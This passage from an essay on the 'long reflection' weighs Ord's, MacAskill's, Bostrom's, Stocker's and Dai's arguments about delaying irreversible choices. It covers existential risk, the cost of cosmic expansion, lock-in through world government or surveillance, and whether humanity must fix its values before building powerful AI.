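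The average value of 1/32 depends on the five factors being independent. They may not be, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about wellbeing and space. If each future had the same score on all five factors, the average would rise to 1/6. The best futures would be much more common, though still rare.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that they rank only a narrow range of futures near the top. If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly-great future has to use most of the reachable universe in almost exactly the best way. A ceiling on value removes the need for scale, but the view can still be fussy about anything bad. Suppose that good and bad things are counted separately, up to equally high ceilings, and that one common-sense utopia gets halfway to the ceiling on good. A civilisation spread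 over all 10²² reachable stars would then lose half of all achievable value if a single star system's worth of it were bad. The main exception is a view that subtracts the bad from the good first and then applies a low ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible because, on a large enough scale, adding one happy solar system could turn a worthless future into a nearly ideal one.

They admit that their conclusion is not intuitive. It implies that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. The result also depends on how people combine views they are unsure about. In one of their examples, a person divides their confidence equally among three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The simple average is about 0.53, so for this person even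 perfect reflection would not quite double the value of common-sense utopia. Other ways of putting the three views on a common scale give the first one more weight and make the possible gain much larger.

A narrow target is also not always hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The case for reflection therefore requires both that the target is narrow and that people would be worse at finding or pursuing it if they started at once.

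### When one ideal is another's disaster

Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, offers an example of how badly a civilisation could go wrong. According to totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. According to critical-level views, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold, and subtracts value if it is below. Bentham's Bulldog points out that a totalist might want to create enormous numbers of barely happy minds, which a critical-level theorist would regard as a nightmare.

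Suppose, for illustration, that the same resources could support either a trillion lives at a welfare of 1 each, or 10 billion lives at a welfare of 50 each, and that the threshold is 5.

| | Value under totalism | Value under the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion lives at welfare 1 | 1,000 billion | −4,000 billion |
| 10 billion lives at welfare 50 | 500 billion | 450 billion |

The totalist's choice is far worse than an empty universe by critical-level standards, while choosing the smaller population forfeits only half of the possible value by totalist standards. A planner torn between the two theories could therefore choose the smaller population without a long reflection. But that compromise is attractive only because of the numbers assumed here. If the resources could support a trillion trillion barely happy lives, choosing the smaller population would forfeit almost everything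 a totalist values, and the planner would have much more to gain from finding out which theory is right.

### The physical price of delay

Even a perfectly safe civilization would lose galaxies by waiting, because the accelerating expansion of space is carrying distant ones permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that a light signal leaving the Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, but nothing farther off, because the space in between will grow too quickly. The region inside this limit, which Ord calls the affectable universe, contains less than 5% of the galaxies that we can currently observe. In about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will be within reach.

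In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the loss from delay at only about one part in five billion a year. He thinks this proportion is what matters, though he acknowledges that the loss might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste". A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. Each year of delay shortens the final reach of a signal by one light year, measured in today's distances, which is one part in 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks about three times as fast, by one part in 5.5 billion.

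By Ord's figure, we would lose about 0.0002% of the reachable universe during a reflection of 10,000 years, and about 0.02% during one of a million years. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, that is about four galaxies a year, or 40,000 over 10,000 years. Ord warns that these limits assume the standard cosmological model, which has strong support but is not settled. If the expansion of space were not accelerating, waiting might not cause this particular loss.

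The loss looks much larger when counted in lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that even if each star supported only 10 billion biological humans, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion lives. Over 10,000 years that comes to more than three trillion trillion.

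Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years wastes only a small part of the time available. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reckoning, a 10,000-year reflection would make up for the lost time if it improved the future by one part in 100,000.

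This reasoning works only for people who do not discount the future. Someone who values a good thing 0.1% less for each year it is delayed, purely because of the delay, would value a future that began 10,000 years late at about 1/22,000 of the same future beginning now. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting in ethics. Anyone who accepts it, even at this low rate, has a strong reason to reject a reflection of that length.

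### How much reflection must achieve

Catastrophe during the wait is likely to be a far greater cost than receding galaxies. The following example is only an illustration. Suppose that humanity faces an existential risk of h per century for as long as it waits, and that acting now would end the risk. Let V be the value of the future if people act now, and let M be the factor by which N centuries of reflection would multiply that value. People who wait get M·V if they survive and nothing if they do not, so the expected value of waiting is (1 − h)ᴺ·M·V. This is greater than V only if

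M > 1/(1 − h)ᴺ

The entries below are the smallest values of M that would justify waits of different lengths, ignoring the tiny loss from cosmic expansion.

| Risk per century | 200 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1.44 | 6.2 | 83 million | 10⁷⁹² |
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 4 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.1% | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.0002 | 1.001 | 1.01 | 2.7 |

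If existential risk is 1% per century, 10,000 years of reflection would have to make the future 2.7 times as good to justify the wait. At 0.01%, an improvement of 1% would be enough. If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate for the present century, 1 in 6, no plausible improvement could justify so long a wait. This is the main reason for putting security first. The loss of reachable galaxies during the wait hardly affects the result, because it amounts to one part in 50 million per century. An existential risk of even one in a million per century would cause an expected loss fifty times as large.

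The size of M depends on how good the future would be without reflection. As an illustration close to his own views, MacAskill supposes that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if it survives, the future would be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figure were exactly 10%, perfect reflection would make the future ten times as good. That would justify waiting up to about 23,000 years at a risk of 1% per century, but less than 1,300 years at a risk of 1 in 6 per century. For the person who values common-sense utopia at 0.53 and expects that future by default, even perfect reflection would justify waiting only about 6,000 years at 1% per century.

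Real reflection might also fail. If it had a one in five chance of leading to the best feasible future, one ten times as valuable, and otherwise changed nothing, the future would be 2.8 times as valuable on average. That would barely justify waiting 10,000 years at an existential risk of 1% per century.

Nobody would have to fix the length of the reflection in advance. Another century is worth having as long as people expect it to improve the future by a larger percentage than the risk they run during it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mentions a 2021 model by Binder with a similar rule, under which the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Under either rule, people should stop waiting when further delay no longer brings enough improvement, even if important questions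 remain open.

Much shorter reflections may also be possible. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once AI can do most intellectual work, a few years might bring more progress than humans could make in a thousand. Even at an existential risk of 1 in 6 per century, a ten-year wait would have to improve the future by only about 2% to be worth the risk. But Ord would hold back superintelligence until after the reflection, so he could not use it to shorten the reflection itself.

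The example may also overstate the case for acting, because it assumes that acting ends all risk. If people faced the same risk whether they acted or waited, any lasting improvement that outweighed the lost time would justify waiting. But if only an irreversible step could reduce the risk, a high risk would be a reason to take that step before the reflection.

### The people who would die waiting

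These calculations leave out people alive today, who have a strong interest in speed. Bostrom considered them in 2003 when he discussed a "person-affecting" form of utilitarianism, on which we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, human extinction is bad because it cuts short existing lives, and the loss of future generations does not count. He argued that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but that someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before new technology can save them.

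His 2026 paper applies this reasoning to superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill them anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could find cures for disease and ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with such medicine they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as

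(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then supposes that safety research reduces the risk over time and that people can choose when to launch. In most of his cases the best delay is still under ten years, though it is longer when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Discounting later years of life at 3% a year also lengthens the best delay, unless life after the launch would be much better than life before it. For many settings of the model, he recommends developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full use.

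If a pause on superintelligence lasted thousands of years, nobody alive today would see it end. At the present rate, about 6 billion people would die in each century of the pause.

Bostrom's calculation counts only expected years of life, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. By this measure, killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be slightly better than leaving everyone with 40 years, and very few people would accept this. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom says in a note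 to the forum version that he set aside the analysis that includes future generations, and that anyone looking for the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors.

How much people now alive would lose by waiting also depends on what the pause would stop. They would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence if the narrower tools that Ord would still allow could cure the diseases of old age. If the reflection came after superintelligence, as MacAskill's 2018 remarks suggest, they could have the new medicine first and would mainly give up access to other stars. Bostrom noted in 2003 that wealth beyond a certain point now adds little to a person's life, but he also thought that advanced technology might turn vast resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers.

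On a strict person-affecting view, a pause longer than a lifetime is almost impossible to justify. As Bostrom explained, a major decision changes which people meet and have children, and so changes who will exist. If humanity paused, the people alive 10,000 years from now would not be better off for it, since without the pause they would never have existed. The pause would therefore burden people alive today while benefiting hardly anyone whose interests count on this view.

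The long reflection is supposed to study population ethics, among other subjects, but the decision to begin it already depends on part of the answer. MacAskill can reply that, under moral uncertainty, even a modest probability that future lives matter could outweigh the interests of the living, because so many of those lives are at stake. This reply requires comparing the two theories on one scale, and moral philosophers do not agree on how to do this. A participant in the same forum discussion suggested treating the person-affecting view as a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral view has influence in proportion to its plausibility. Delegates for the living might then accept a long pause on settling the stars in return for early and generous research on ageing.

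### When careful people are not in charge

The case for waiting relies on option value. If humanity survives with its choices open, later and wiser people can decide. Lukas Gloor questions how much this is worth in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which MichaelA quotes at length. Gloor calls a value system downside-focused if, in practice, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. People with such values worry especially about suffering risk, the risk of a future with suffering on an enormous scale. Some effective altruists had argued that even these people should give priority to preventing extinction, because if our descendants concluded after careful thought that suffering matters most, they could choose not to settle space, or settle it very cautiously.

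Gloor replies that this option protects people "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". If thoughtful and compassionate people control the future and are willing to change their minds, they will already have avoided most bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people have control, so nobody will use the option.

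Suppose, again only as an illustration, that careful people gain control in 20% of the futures in which humanity survives, and that they would cause 10 units of suffering if they did not reflect. The other 80% of futures go wrong and contain 100 units each. The expected suffering is then 82 units. If the careful people always used their option to prevent their 10 units, it would fall only to 80.

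MacAskill, crediting Trammell, also argues that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in the long run. The people who benefit from a narrow escape may therefore be less able than average to carry out a careful reflection.

Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, especially for people who see a substantial chance that very good futures matter a great deal. Some downside risks would remain after a long reflection, and careful people could still reduce them. Our descendants might also discover that humanity could cause or permit terrible suffering by failing to act, which would make their survival more valuable even to someone with downside-focused values.

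His objection applies fully to a plan that prevents extinction and leaves everything else for later. Ord's first stage is broader, because he also counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Work that makes dystopia less likely, or helps careful people gain influence, addresses the other 80% of futures in the example. But Ord's definition does not cover everything Gloor fears. A civilisation could achieve most of what other moral views value and still contain enormous suffering, which would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

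How much this gap matters depends partly on how heavily suffering should count. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering should count roughly four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. But he also expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create great harm, and he thinks suffering risks are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that making good futures better is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain. Gloor thinks people are probably better placed to reduce the most pressing suffering risks now than later, partly because it may be too late by then.

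## Whether security already requires a choice of values

A high existential risk is a good reason to seek safety before reflecting, but a much weaker one if humanity can become safe only by making irreversible choices about how to live. Felix Stocker argued in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that humanity is in this position. He thinks the decisions that would bring security are the same ones that MacAskill and Ord want the reflection to examine.

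### Stocker's objection

As Stocker reads the plan, humanity must deal with every threat of extinction before it takes any decision that might raise suffering risk. He doubts that it can. Nuclear war is the danger people understand best, and the threat comes more from politics than from engineering. Removing it would take very different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power with a nuclear monopoly. Pandemics and badly designed AI may also call for political change. But a careful humanity would want to think about whether to create a new world order before creating one.

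Human enhancement raises the same difficulty. MacAskill hopes that "intellectually augmented people" might take part in the reflection and help it reach the right answer. Stocker replies that whether people should redesign themselves is one of the main questions the reflection would have to consider. If people redesign themselves before the reflection, they may already have put the best future out of reach.

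Stocker doubts that humanity could remove every threat of extinction without significantly increasing suffering risk, or at least changing it unpredictably. Later generations might regret the steps that made them safe, as we regret the environmental damage of the Industrial Revolution. Stocker thinks they may be able to repair environmental damage, but he doubts that they could reverse human enhancement or certain political reforms.

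The people who reflect might also be poor judges of the steps that made them safe. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and Stocker suspects that the philosophers of the long reflection would defend their own society just as blindly. He asks what would happen if humanity had become safe by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs. People who owed their safety to this would have a strong motive to conclude that those minds did not matter.

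The EA Forum entry on the long reflection generalizes from objections like this. It calls the trade-offs between reducing risk and keeping moral options open "pervasive and inescapable", and suggests that dividing humanity's strategy into two stages may make no sense.

This objection contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that people could not undo the measures that bring security. The second is that those measures favour some values over others. The third is that, because the definition of an existential catastrophe includes permanent dystopia, nobody can tell whether humanity is secure without already having a view about which futures are bad. Destroying the last samples of a deadly virus, for example, is irreversible but takes no side in any serious moral dispute. A ten-year treaty that lets the present nuclear powers keep their weapons favours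 those powers, but only until it expires.

### Nuclear weapons

Stocker writes of eliminating the danger of nuclear war, but Ord asks for less. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, far below his total of 1 in 6 for all existential risks, because even an all-out war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Modest steps could reduce a risk of that size. In 2020 he recommended renewing New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. It was due to expire the following year, and renewing a temporary treaty settles very little for the long term.

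Great-power war is a larger problem than the weapons alone. Ord thinks removing the chance of such a war this century might cut total existential risk by as much as a tenth, which would be nearly 1.7 percentage points, or about seventeen times the direct risk from nuclear war. Arms treaties alone would not end the rivalry between great powers, so Stocker's point about politics still applies.

The main choice of values is how much national independence people should give up for peace. States have been reluctant to give up any. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) argues that the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic weapons, failed in 1946 because no state would trust a world government while other nations had atomic bombs or could soon have them. It adds that the people who drafted the plan quietly meant it to fail so that both superpowers could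 continue their atomic projects.

Whether people could undo a political solution depends on its form. A single state with a nuclear monopoly might resist any attempt to end it. At the other extreme, members of the Federal Union proposed by the economist James Yunker could leave peacefully. *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear …* observes that this design avoids violent repression of members who want to secede, but does not aim to end the nuclear danger quickly. It would make people safer gradually, through cooperation and greater economic equality between members. But a member could leave and rearm, so the union gives up some security to stay reversible.

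How much security people should give up depends on how long they need to stay safe. Suppose people could choose between a treaty that members can leave, under which existential risk is 1% per century, and a permanent authority that cuts the risk to 0.1% per century but has a 5% chance of locking in a dystopia when it is founded. These invented numbers illustrate how the comparison changes with time.

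| Length of the reflection | Chance of catastrophe under the treaty | Chance of catastrophe under the permanent authority |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 500 years | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 years | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 years | 63% | 14% |

The treaty is safer for about the first 570 years, and the permanent authority is safer after that. So the longer the reflection that MacAskill and Ord want, the stronger the case for an irreversible step before it begins. They might reply that people could live under the treaty for a century or two, study the alternatives, and set up something more permanent only if they still thought it worth the risk. In that case, some of the reflection would come before full security.

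Stocker also assumes that a new world order would come about because of the search for security. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that one is likely even without that search. According to the paper, several prominent theories of international relations imply that humanity, if it survives, will probably unite under a "world system of governance". This is a set of global institutions and norms that settle disputes and reduce competition between great powers, and it need not be a single state. If the paper is right, humanity cannot keep the question of global order open by putting it off, because an order will emerge from rivalry and bargaining in the meantime.

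A loose system would also fix fewer values than the government Stocker has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* distinguishes a world government, which has central and coercive authority, from global governance, which performs similar functions in a looser, more decentralised way. But the entry questions whether governance without government can provide global security. If it cannot, we still face Stocker's choice between a divided world and a world state.

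### A vulnerable world

Security would require far greater sacrifices if Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is correct. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion from a little metal, some glass and an electric current. Millions of people would then have been able to destroy a city, and a few of them would probably have done so.

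Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, as he describes it, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and human motives are so varied that some people would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves.

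Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective policing that stops attacks before they happen, and effective global governance. He thinks a general solution would need the last two. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device that continuously transmits sound and video, and officers intervene when screening software detects something suspicious. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that surveillance and global governance carry grave risks.

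Such a system would put safety above privacy and give somebody the power to decide what counts as dangerous. Narrowing the range of human motives would go further, because it would change what people want before they had worked out what was worth wanting. It would do this by removing the unusual minds on which moral progress may depend.

One danger is oppression, because the people who ran the surveillance system might refuse to give it up. But even rulers who wanted to end it might be unable to. If anyone could build a bomb at the kitchen table, a later generation that cared more about privacy could not switch off the surveillance without risking disaster. They would be bound by their ancestors' choice. People can still dismantle a system they built as a precaution as long as nobody has drawn a black ball.

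Bostrom's hypothesis also covers disasters less severe than existential ones. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from a disaster of that size. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if existential security did not require universal surveillance. Narrower measures might also be enough against some black balls. For example, states could monitor companies that make synthetic DNA rather than everybody's conversations.

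In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) warn of response risk, their term for the danger that a response to existential risk will itself do humanity net harm. They say history offers many precedents, and they think the study of existential risk currently carries a high response risk. One example would be a society that built a surveillance state to guard against a civilization-destroying technology that was never invented.

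A reader put this worry to Ord in March 2020, when Aaron Gertler, a moderator of the EA Forum, invited questions for an online event. The reader liked Ord's three-part strategy but asked whether humanity might have to lock some things in before it could reflect. The reader worried that Bostrom's policing and governance might lead to permanent totalitarianism, or might entrench extreme caution and stifle free thought. Avoiding disaster with AI might also require choices that are hard to reverse, and people would then need some idea in advance of what they should ultimately value. Ord answered eleven questions on video, but not this one. The nearest thing to an answer is in the endnotes of his book and in his later exchange with Dai.

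### Powerful AI

A powerful AI system has to pursue some aims from the day it starts work, so its makers cannot leave the choice entirely to later generations. In 2018, MacAskill advised solving the problem of controlling AI and putting off the question of what is right. He imagined "lapdog AIs" that ran the economy and did what people told them.

An obedient AI system needs no moral theory of its own, but its makers still choose between values when they decide whom it obeys, what it does when those people disagree, and which orders it refuses. A system that obeys its owner gives the owner's values more influence, and one that obeys a majority may fail to protect minorities. These choices are narrower than telling an AI to find out what is right and then do it. People can also revise them as long as they can correct the system or shut it down. That is an advantage of MacAskill's advice, but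 only the people in control of the system have that power, so if they are few and like the result, nobody else can change it.

Another reader in Gertler's thread doubted that a long reflection was compatible with building such AI. In this reader's view, once a superintelligence served human aims, humans would have little left to work out and could do the rest quickly with its help, so most of the reflection on values would have to happen before the AI was built. MacAskill could answer that the AI should supply arguments while people keep the final judgement, and that people may need a long time to judge well.

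Stocker considers a reflection carried out by computer in a few days. He cites estimates that all the human minds that have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² per second. Such a computer could repeat the whole history of human thought in a millionth of a second. He grants that a reflection lasting days would avoid much of the political difficulty of one lasting millennia. But people would have to build the computer first, and they might set themselves on the path to dystopia while building it.

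Ord's solution is to hold back superintelligence. This also favours some values, since it sacrifices the interests of people who might have lived much longer with its help. But where waiting is possible, a good argument for it is that people can change their minds at any time, which they may never be able to do once superintelligence is built.

A long reflection may not be possible in a divided world. MichaelA wrote that it requires risk to be so low that nobody has to lock in their best guess "to avoid being preempted by something worse". A developer who expects a rival to build superintelligence soon, and to give it worse aims, has a reason to act first. Its values would then shape the future because it won a race. Stocker's objection is strongest in this case, since the race would leave humanity no time to reflect and perhaps no way to change the result.

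### Fixing as little as possible

Ord accepts that security involves some lock-in. In endnotes that MichaelA quotes, he sees a tension between committing humanity to avoid existential catastrophe and the principle of locking in as little as possible. He answers that fixing a small number of constraints can prevent a much larger and worse lock-in. For example, a ban on private nuclear weapons closes one option to keep many others open.

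In *The Precipice*, he therefore prefers the bare minimum of binding international constraints to a single world government. Ord returned to the subject in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022), a contribution to the United Nations' *Human Development Report*. But even a minimal institution would require states to give up some sovereignty. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* holds that they would do so only with strong and lasting support. It suggests that new crises could make the idea acceptable, as the Second World War did for the United Nations.

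Ord also suggests making the constraints hard but not impossible to change, like a national constitution that later generations can amend if a large majority agrees. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times, each time with the consent of three-quarters of the states. This shows that a rule can last for more than two centuries and still change. It is weaker evidence that a rule could do so for ten thousand years, and it doesn't show that the right changes pass. If a reform needs three-quarters of the votes, just over a quarter can block it, so the people who benefit from a mistaken rule may be able to keep it for as long as they hold that share.

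Ord's minimum also depends on the technology. A few constraints on a handful of states may be enough for nuclear weapons, because making them takes large factories and rare materials. Much cheaper weapons would require constraints on everyone. The minimum could then be very large, and it would still be a choice about how people should live.

### Whether openness is neutral

MacAskill hoped to avoid taking sides by promoting only goods that serve almost any moral view: intelligence, knowledge, empathy, time and cooperation. He said that a higher IQ seems "strictly good", all else equal, but in practice all else is rarely equal. Greater intelligence helps cruel people as well as kind ones, and some ways of raising it would change human nature, which Stocker lists among the choices that should wait. Cooperation can also serve an oppressive majority. More time and better knowledge of the world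 seem easier to defend on almost any view, but they too are useful mainly for what people do with them.

It is hard to list measures that nobody would dispute. A commenter below *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposed starting with changes that almost everyone agrees are not unethical, such as ending poverty, reversing climate change, and replacing factory-farmed meat with plant-based food that tastes as good, but wondered in a note whether the last qualified. The commenter also suggested tying the future to humanity's 2026 values, then observed that past civilisations with the same idea might have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

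Even keeping the future open, which might seem to promote no particular good, involves a choice of values. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Joshua Stein objects that openness and flexibility "are themselves values, and often controversial ones". He adds that future generations may come to regret the open society that MacAskill favours. He still considers openness the most prudent way to respect the autonomy of future people, but autonomy is also a value, and some moral traditions rank it below obedience or salvation.

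Someone who is certain that only one religion saves souls would see an open future as one in which people remain free to be damned, and a great many souls could be lost over ten thousand years of it. MacAskill could reply that the believer should still prefer an open future to one that a rival faith has locked in. That is a good argument for a believer who does not expect to win, but it will not persuade one who is about to gain control of a world government or the first superintelligence.

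Keeping the future open favors some values over others, but MacAskill does not need it to be strictly neutral. In 2018 he was looking for something that people with different values could all support, and many people could accept openness as their second choice. This compromise depends on nobody being powerful enough to get their first choice. Security measures that concentrate power would therefore weaken the agreement that the reflection depends on, even if the people who introduced them sincerely wanted to keep the future open.

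### A judgement inside the definition

Stocker treats extinction and suffering as separate risks and fears that removing one will increase the other. Ord can reply that a permanent dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe under his definition. If a world government ended nuclear war and then enslaved everyone forever, humanity would not have reached existential security, and the first stage of the plan would have failed.

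The reply works only if people can recognise a dystopia. Suppose a permanent surveillance state keeps its citizens safe and contented. A liberal might think it had ruined humanity's potential, while someone who cares mainly about happiness might think most of that potential had been fulfilled. They could agree on every fact about this state and still disagree about whether it was secure. In *Existential security*, Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) criticise the field for passing over such questions. They write that many of its researchers take security to be attainable and good, and have done little to define existential risk beyond stressing its scale or probability.

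One possible solution is to judge an arrangement by whether later people could leave it. The contented surveillance state would then be a catastrophe because its citizens could not change it, whatever they concluded about happiness or freedom. This fits the principle Ord suggests in *The Precipice*, to preserve our options. It also settles the dispute between the liberal and the defender of happiness without requiring us to decide which of them is right.

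People would still have to decide which options are worth preserving, because they cannot keep them all. They cannot both settle other galaxies and leave them untouched, and if they wait too long, settling them will become impossible. Ord recognises that some options, such as humanity deliberately causing its own extinction, are dangerous because taking them would remove nearly all the others. He would make such a choice very hard, by delaying it or requiring a large supermajority, but he would not rule it out for ever. He wants to allow for "the unlikely possibility" that our descendants conclude extinction would be for the best. Someone who believes that humanity has an absolute duty to survive would object to leaving that choice open at all.

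Cremer and Kemp suggest a different way to keep values out of the subject, which is to separate the study of existential risk from the ethics of extinction and from judgements about which forms of society are good or bad. If the first stage of Ord's plan followed this advice, it would aim only to prevent extinction and permanent collapse, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. But a tyranny that could last for ever would then count as secure, provided it kept its subjects alive. Stocker fears that outcome most, and a plan to avoid it has to include some judgement about societies.

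This judgement does not require a complete theory of value. People can agree that permanent slavery would be a disaster without agreeing on what an ideal society would look like, just as doctors can recognise a disease without agreeing on a definition of perfect health. The definition causes serious trouble mainly when a society is permanent and some reasonable people think it is good.

### Dai's Long Self-Correction

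Wei Dai proposed *The Long (Self-)Correction* in 2026 because he thinks the phrase "long reflection" misdescribes the problem. It suggests that humans have lacked only the time to think, and that with more of it, or with AI to help, they could go on to build powerful technologies safely. A pause in AI development has a similar weakness in his view, because it leaves open what people are waiting for. He believes humans are at present too flawed to build powerful AI, to oversee it, or to serve as the model for its values. He lists eight flaws:

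1. We have no workable moral framework. Theories that judge actions by their consequences, by rules or by the character of the person acting all have serious problems.
2. We are bad at philosophy and at long-range strategy.
3. We do not realise how bad we are. Dai's examples include the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, which he says both tried to maximise their impact while overrating their own competence.
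4. Morality in practice is a kind of status game, which in most places discourages careful strategy and philosophy.
5. People want power and social status, which one person can gain only at another's expense, yet they almost never discuss these motives when they plan how to improve the future.
6. We are easy to manipulate, through flattery, hero worship, infatuation, spirituality or plausible philosophical arguments, and we can also go astray without anyone's help.
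7. We do not understand the nature of philosophy, so we do not know how to fix many of these problems even in principle.
8. We do not see how many flaws we have or how they interact, so we put too much trust in partial solutions, such as making AI obey humans or making sure that the right people win the AI race.

Dai leaves out widespread ignorance and humanity's weakness at large-scale coordination, such as getting good government policies adopted, because he wants to name only flaws hard to fix even with AI or greater intelligence. He is hopeful because humans seem to have made progress on those flaws over a very long time, although he calls the progress mysterious. If people preserve the conditions that allow this progress, and give nobody the power to stop it permanently, they may eventually be able to justify reshaping the universe.

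Dai therefore changes the order of Ord's plan and expects existential security only after the correction has largely finished. Even if humanity had removed every other danger, its flaws would remain, and in the early stages nothing could ensure that the correction stayed on course. People might become trapped in mistaken values, or grow overconfident and end the correction too soon. He points out that either failure could permanently destroy humanity's potential and so count as an existential catastrophe.

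Ord replied that he agreed with so much of this that he did not see their proposals as alternatives. He regards Dai's list as a guide to what people would have to fix during the long reflection, and says he had not explicitly thought about many of the flaws when he wrote his book. However, he is not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement, since it is unclear what standard we fall short of. He also counts gaining scientific knowledge, which Dai's list leaves out, as part of the reflection.

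Ord holds that his order of the stages is "roughly right". He grants that the deliberation may contain traps, but he expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He is less worried than Dai about a bad start, partly because he does not want to give the process a formal structure that could doom it from the outset. The moral progress he sees in the past three thousand years happened without such a structure.

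If, as Dai argues, reflection can itself end in an existential catastrophe, then existential security, which requires the total risk to be small, cannot be complete before reflection starts. Part of the risk falls only as people reflect and improve. But people also cannot wait until they have corrected all their flaws before reducing the other risks. If existential risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only about a 16% chance of surviving the first thousand years of Dai's process. People therefore have to reduce the dangers from war, pathogens and AI early, while they still have most of the flaws Dai lists.

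Other readers questioned how much correction is necessary. One argued that poor coordination, which Dai mentions only in passing, is the true bottleneck, because people need coordination both to contain the risks and to run any long correction. The same reader warned that the pursuit of status may be useful in ways nobody yet understands, so trying to remove it could do harm. Another asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe, and suspected that the answer was never. A third suggested that because people learn by trial and error, they may only need to keep their errors small and slow enough to correct, which would be easier than first becoming much wiser.

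### A weaker order

Almost any policy favours some values over others, including carrying on as before. If that alone were enough reason to reject Ord's plan, it would be enough to reject every alternative too. A biased measure does limited harm if later people can change it, and an irreversible one, such as destroying a virus, may be acceptable if hardly anyone objects. Stocker's objection still applies to measures that take sides in a serious dispute and that nobody could later undo.

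Nuclear arms control usually falls outside that group, though a permanent world state might not. Preventive policing would fall inside it if someone invented a black ball, since later generations could not safely give up the surveillance. Superintelligence built in a race would be the clearest case. The problem with the definition also remains, but mostly for futures that reasonable people disagree about.

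Ord's text supports a sequence that can accommodate much of this. He writes in *The Precipice* that people would not have to complete the long reflection before moving forward, but would need to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aim before each bold step that might be irreversible. This requires deliberation before particular choices, and people can apply that requirement well before they reach full security. He also accepts that some ethical questions may be even more urgent than security, and wants people to explore those at the same time.

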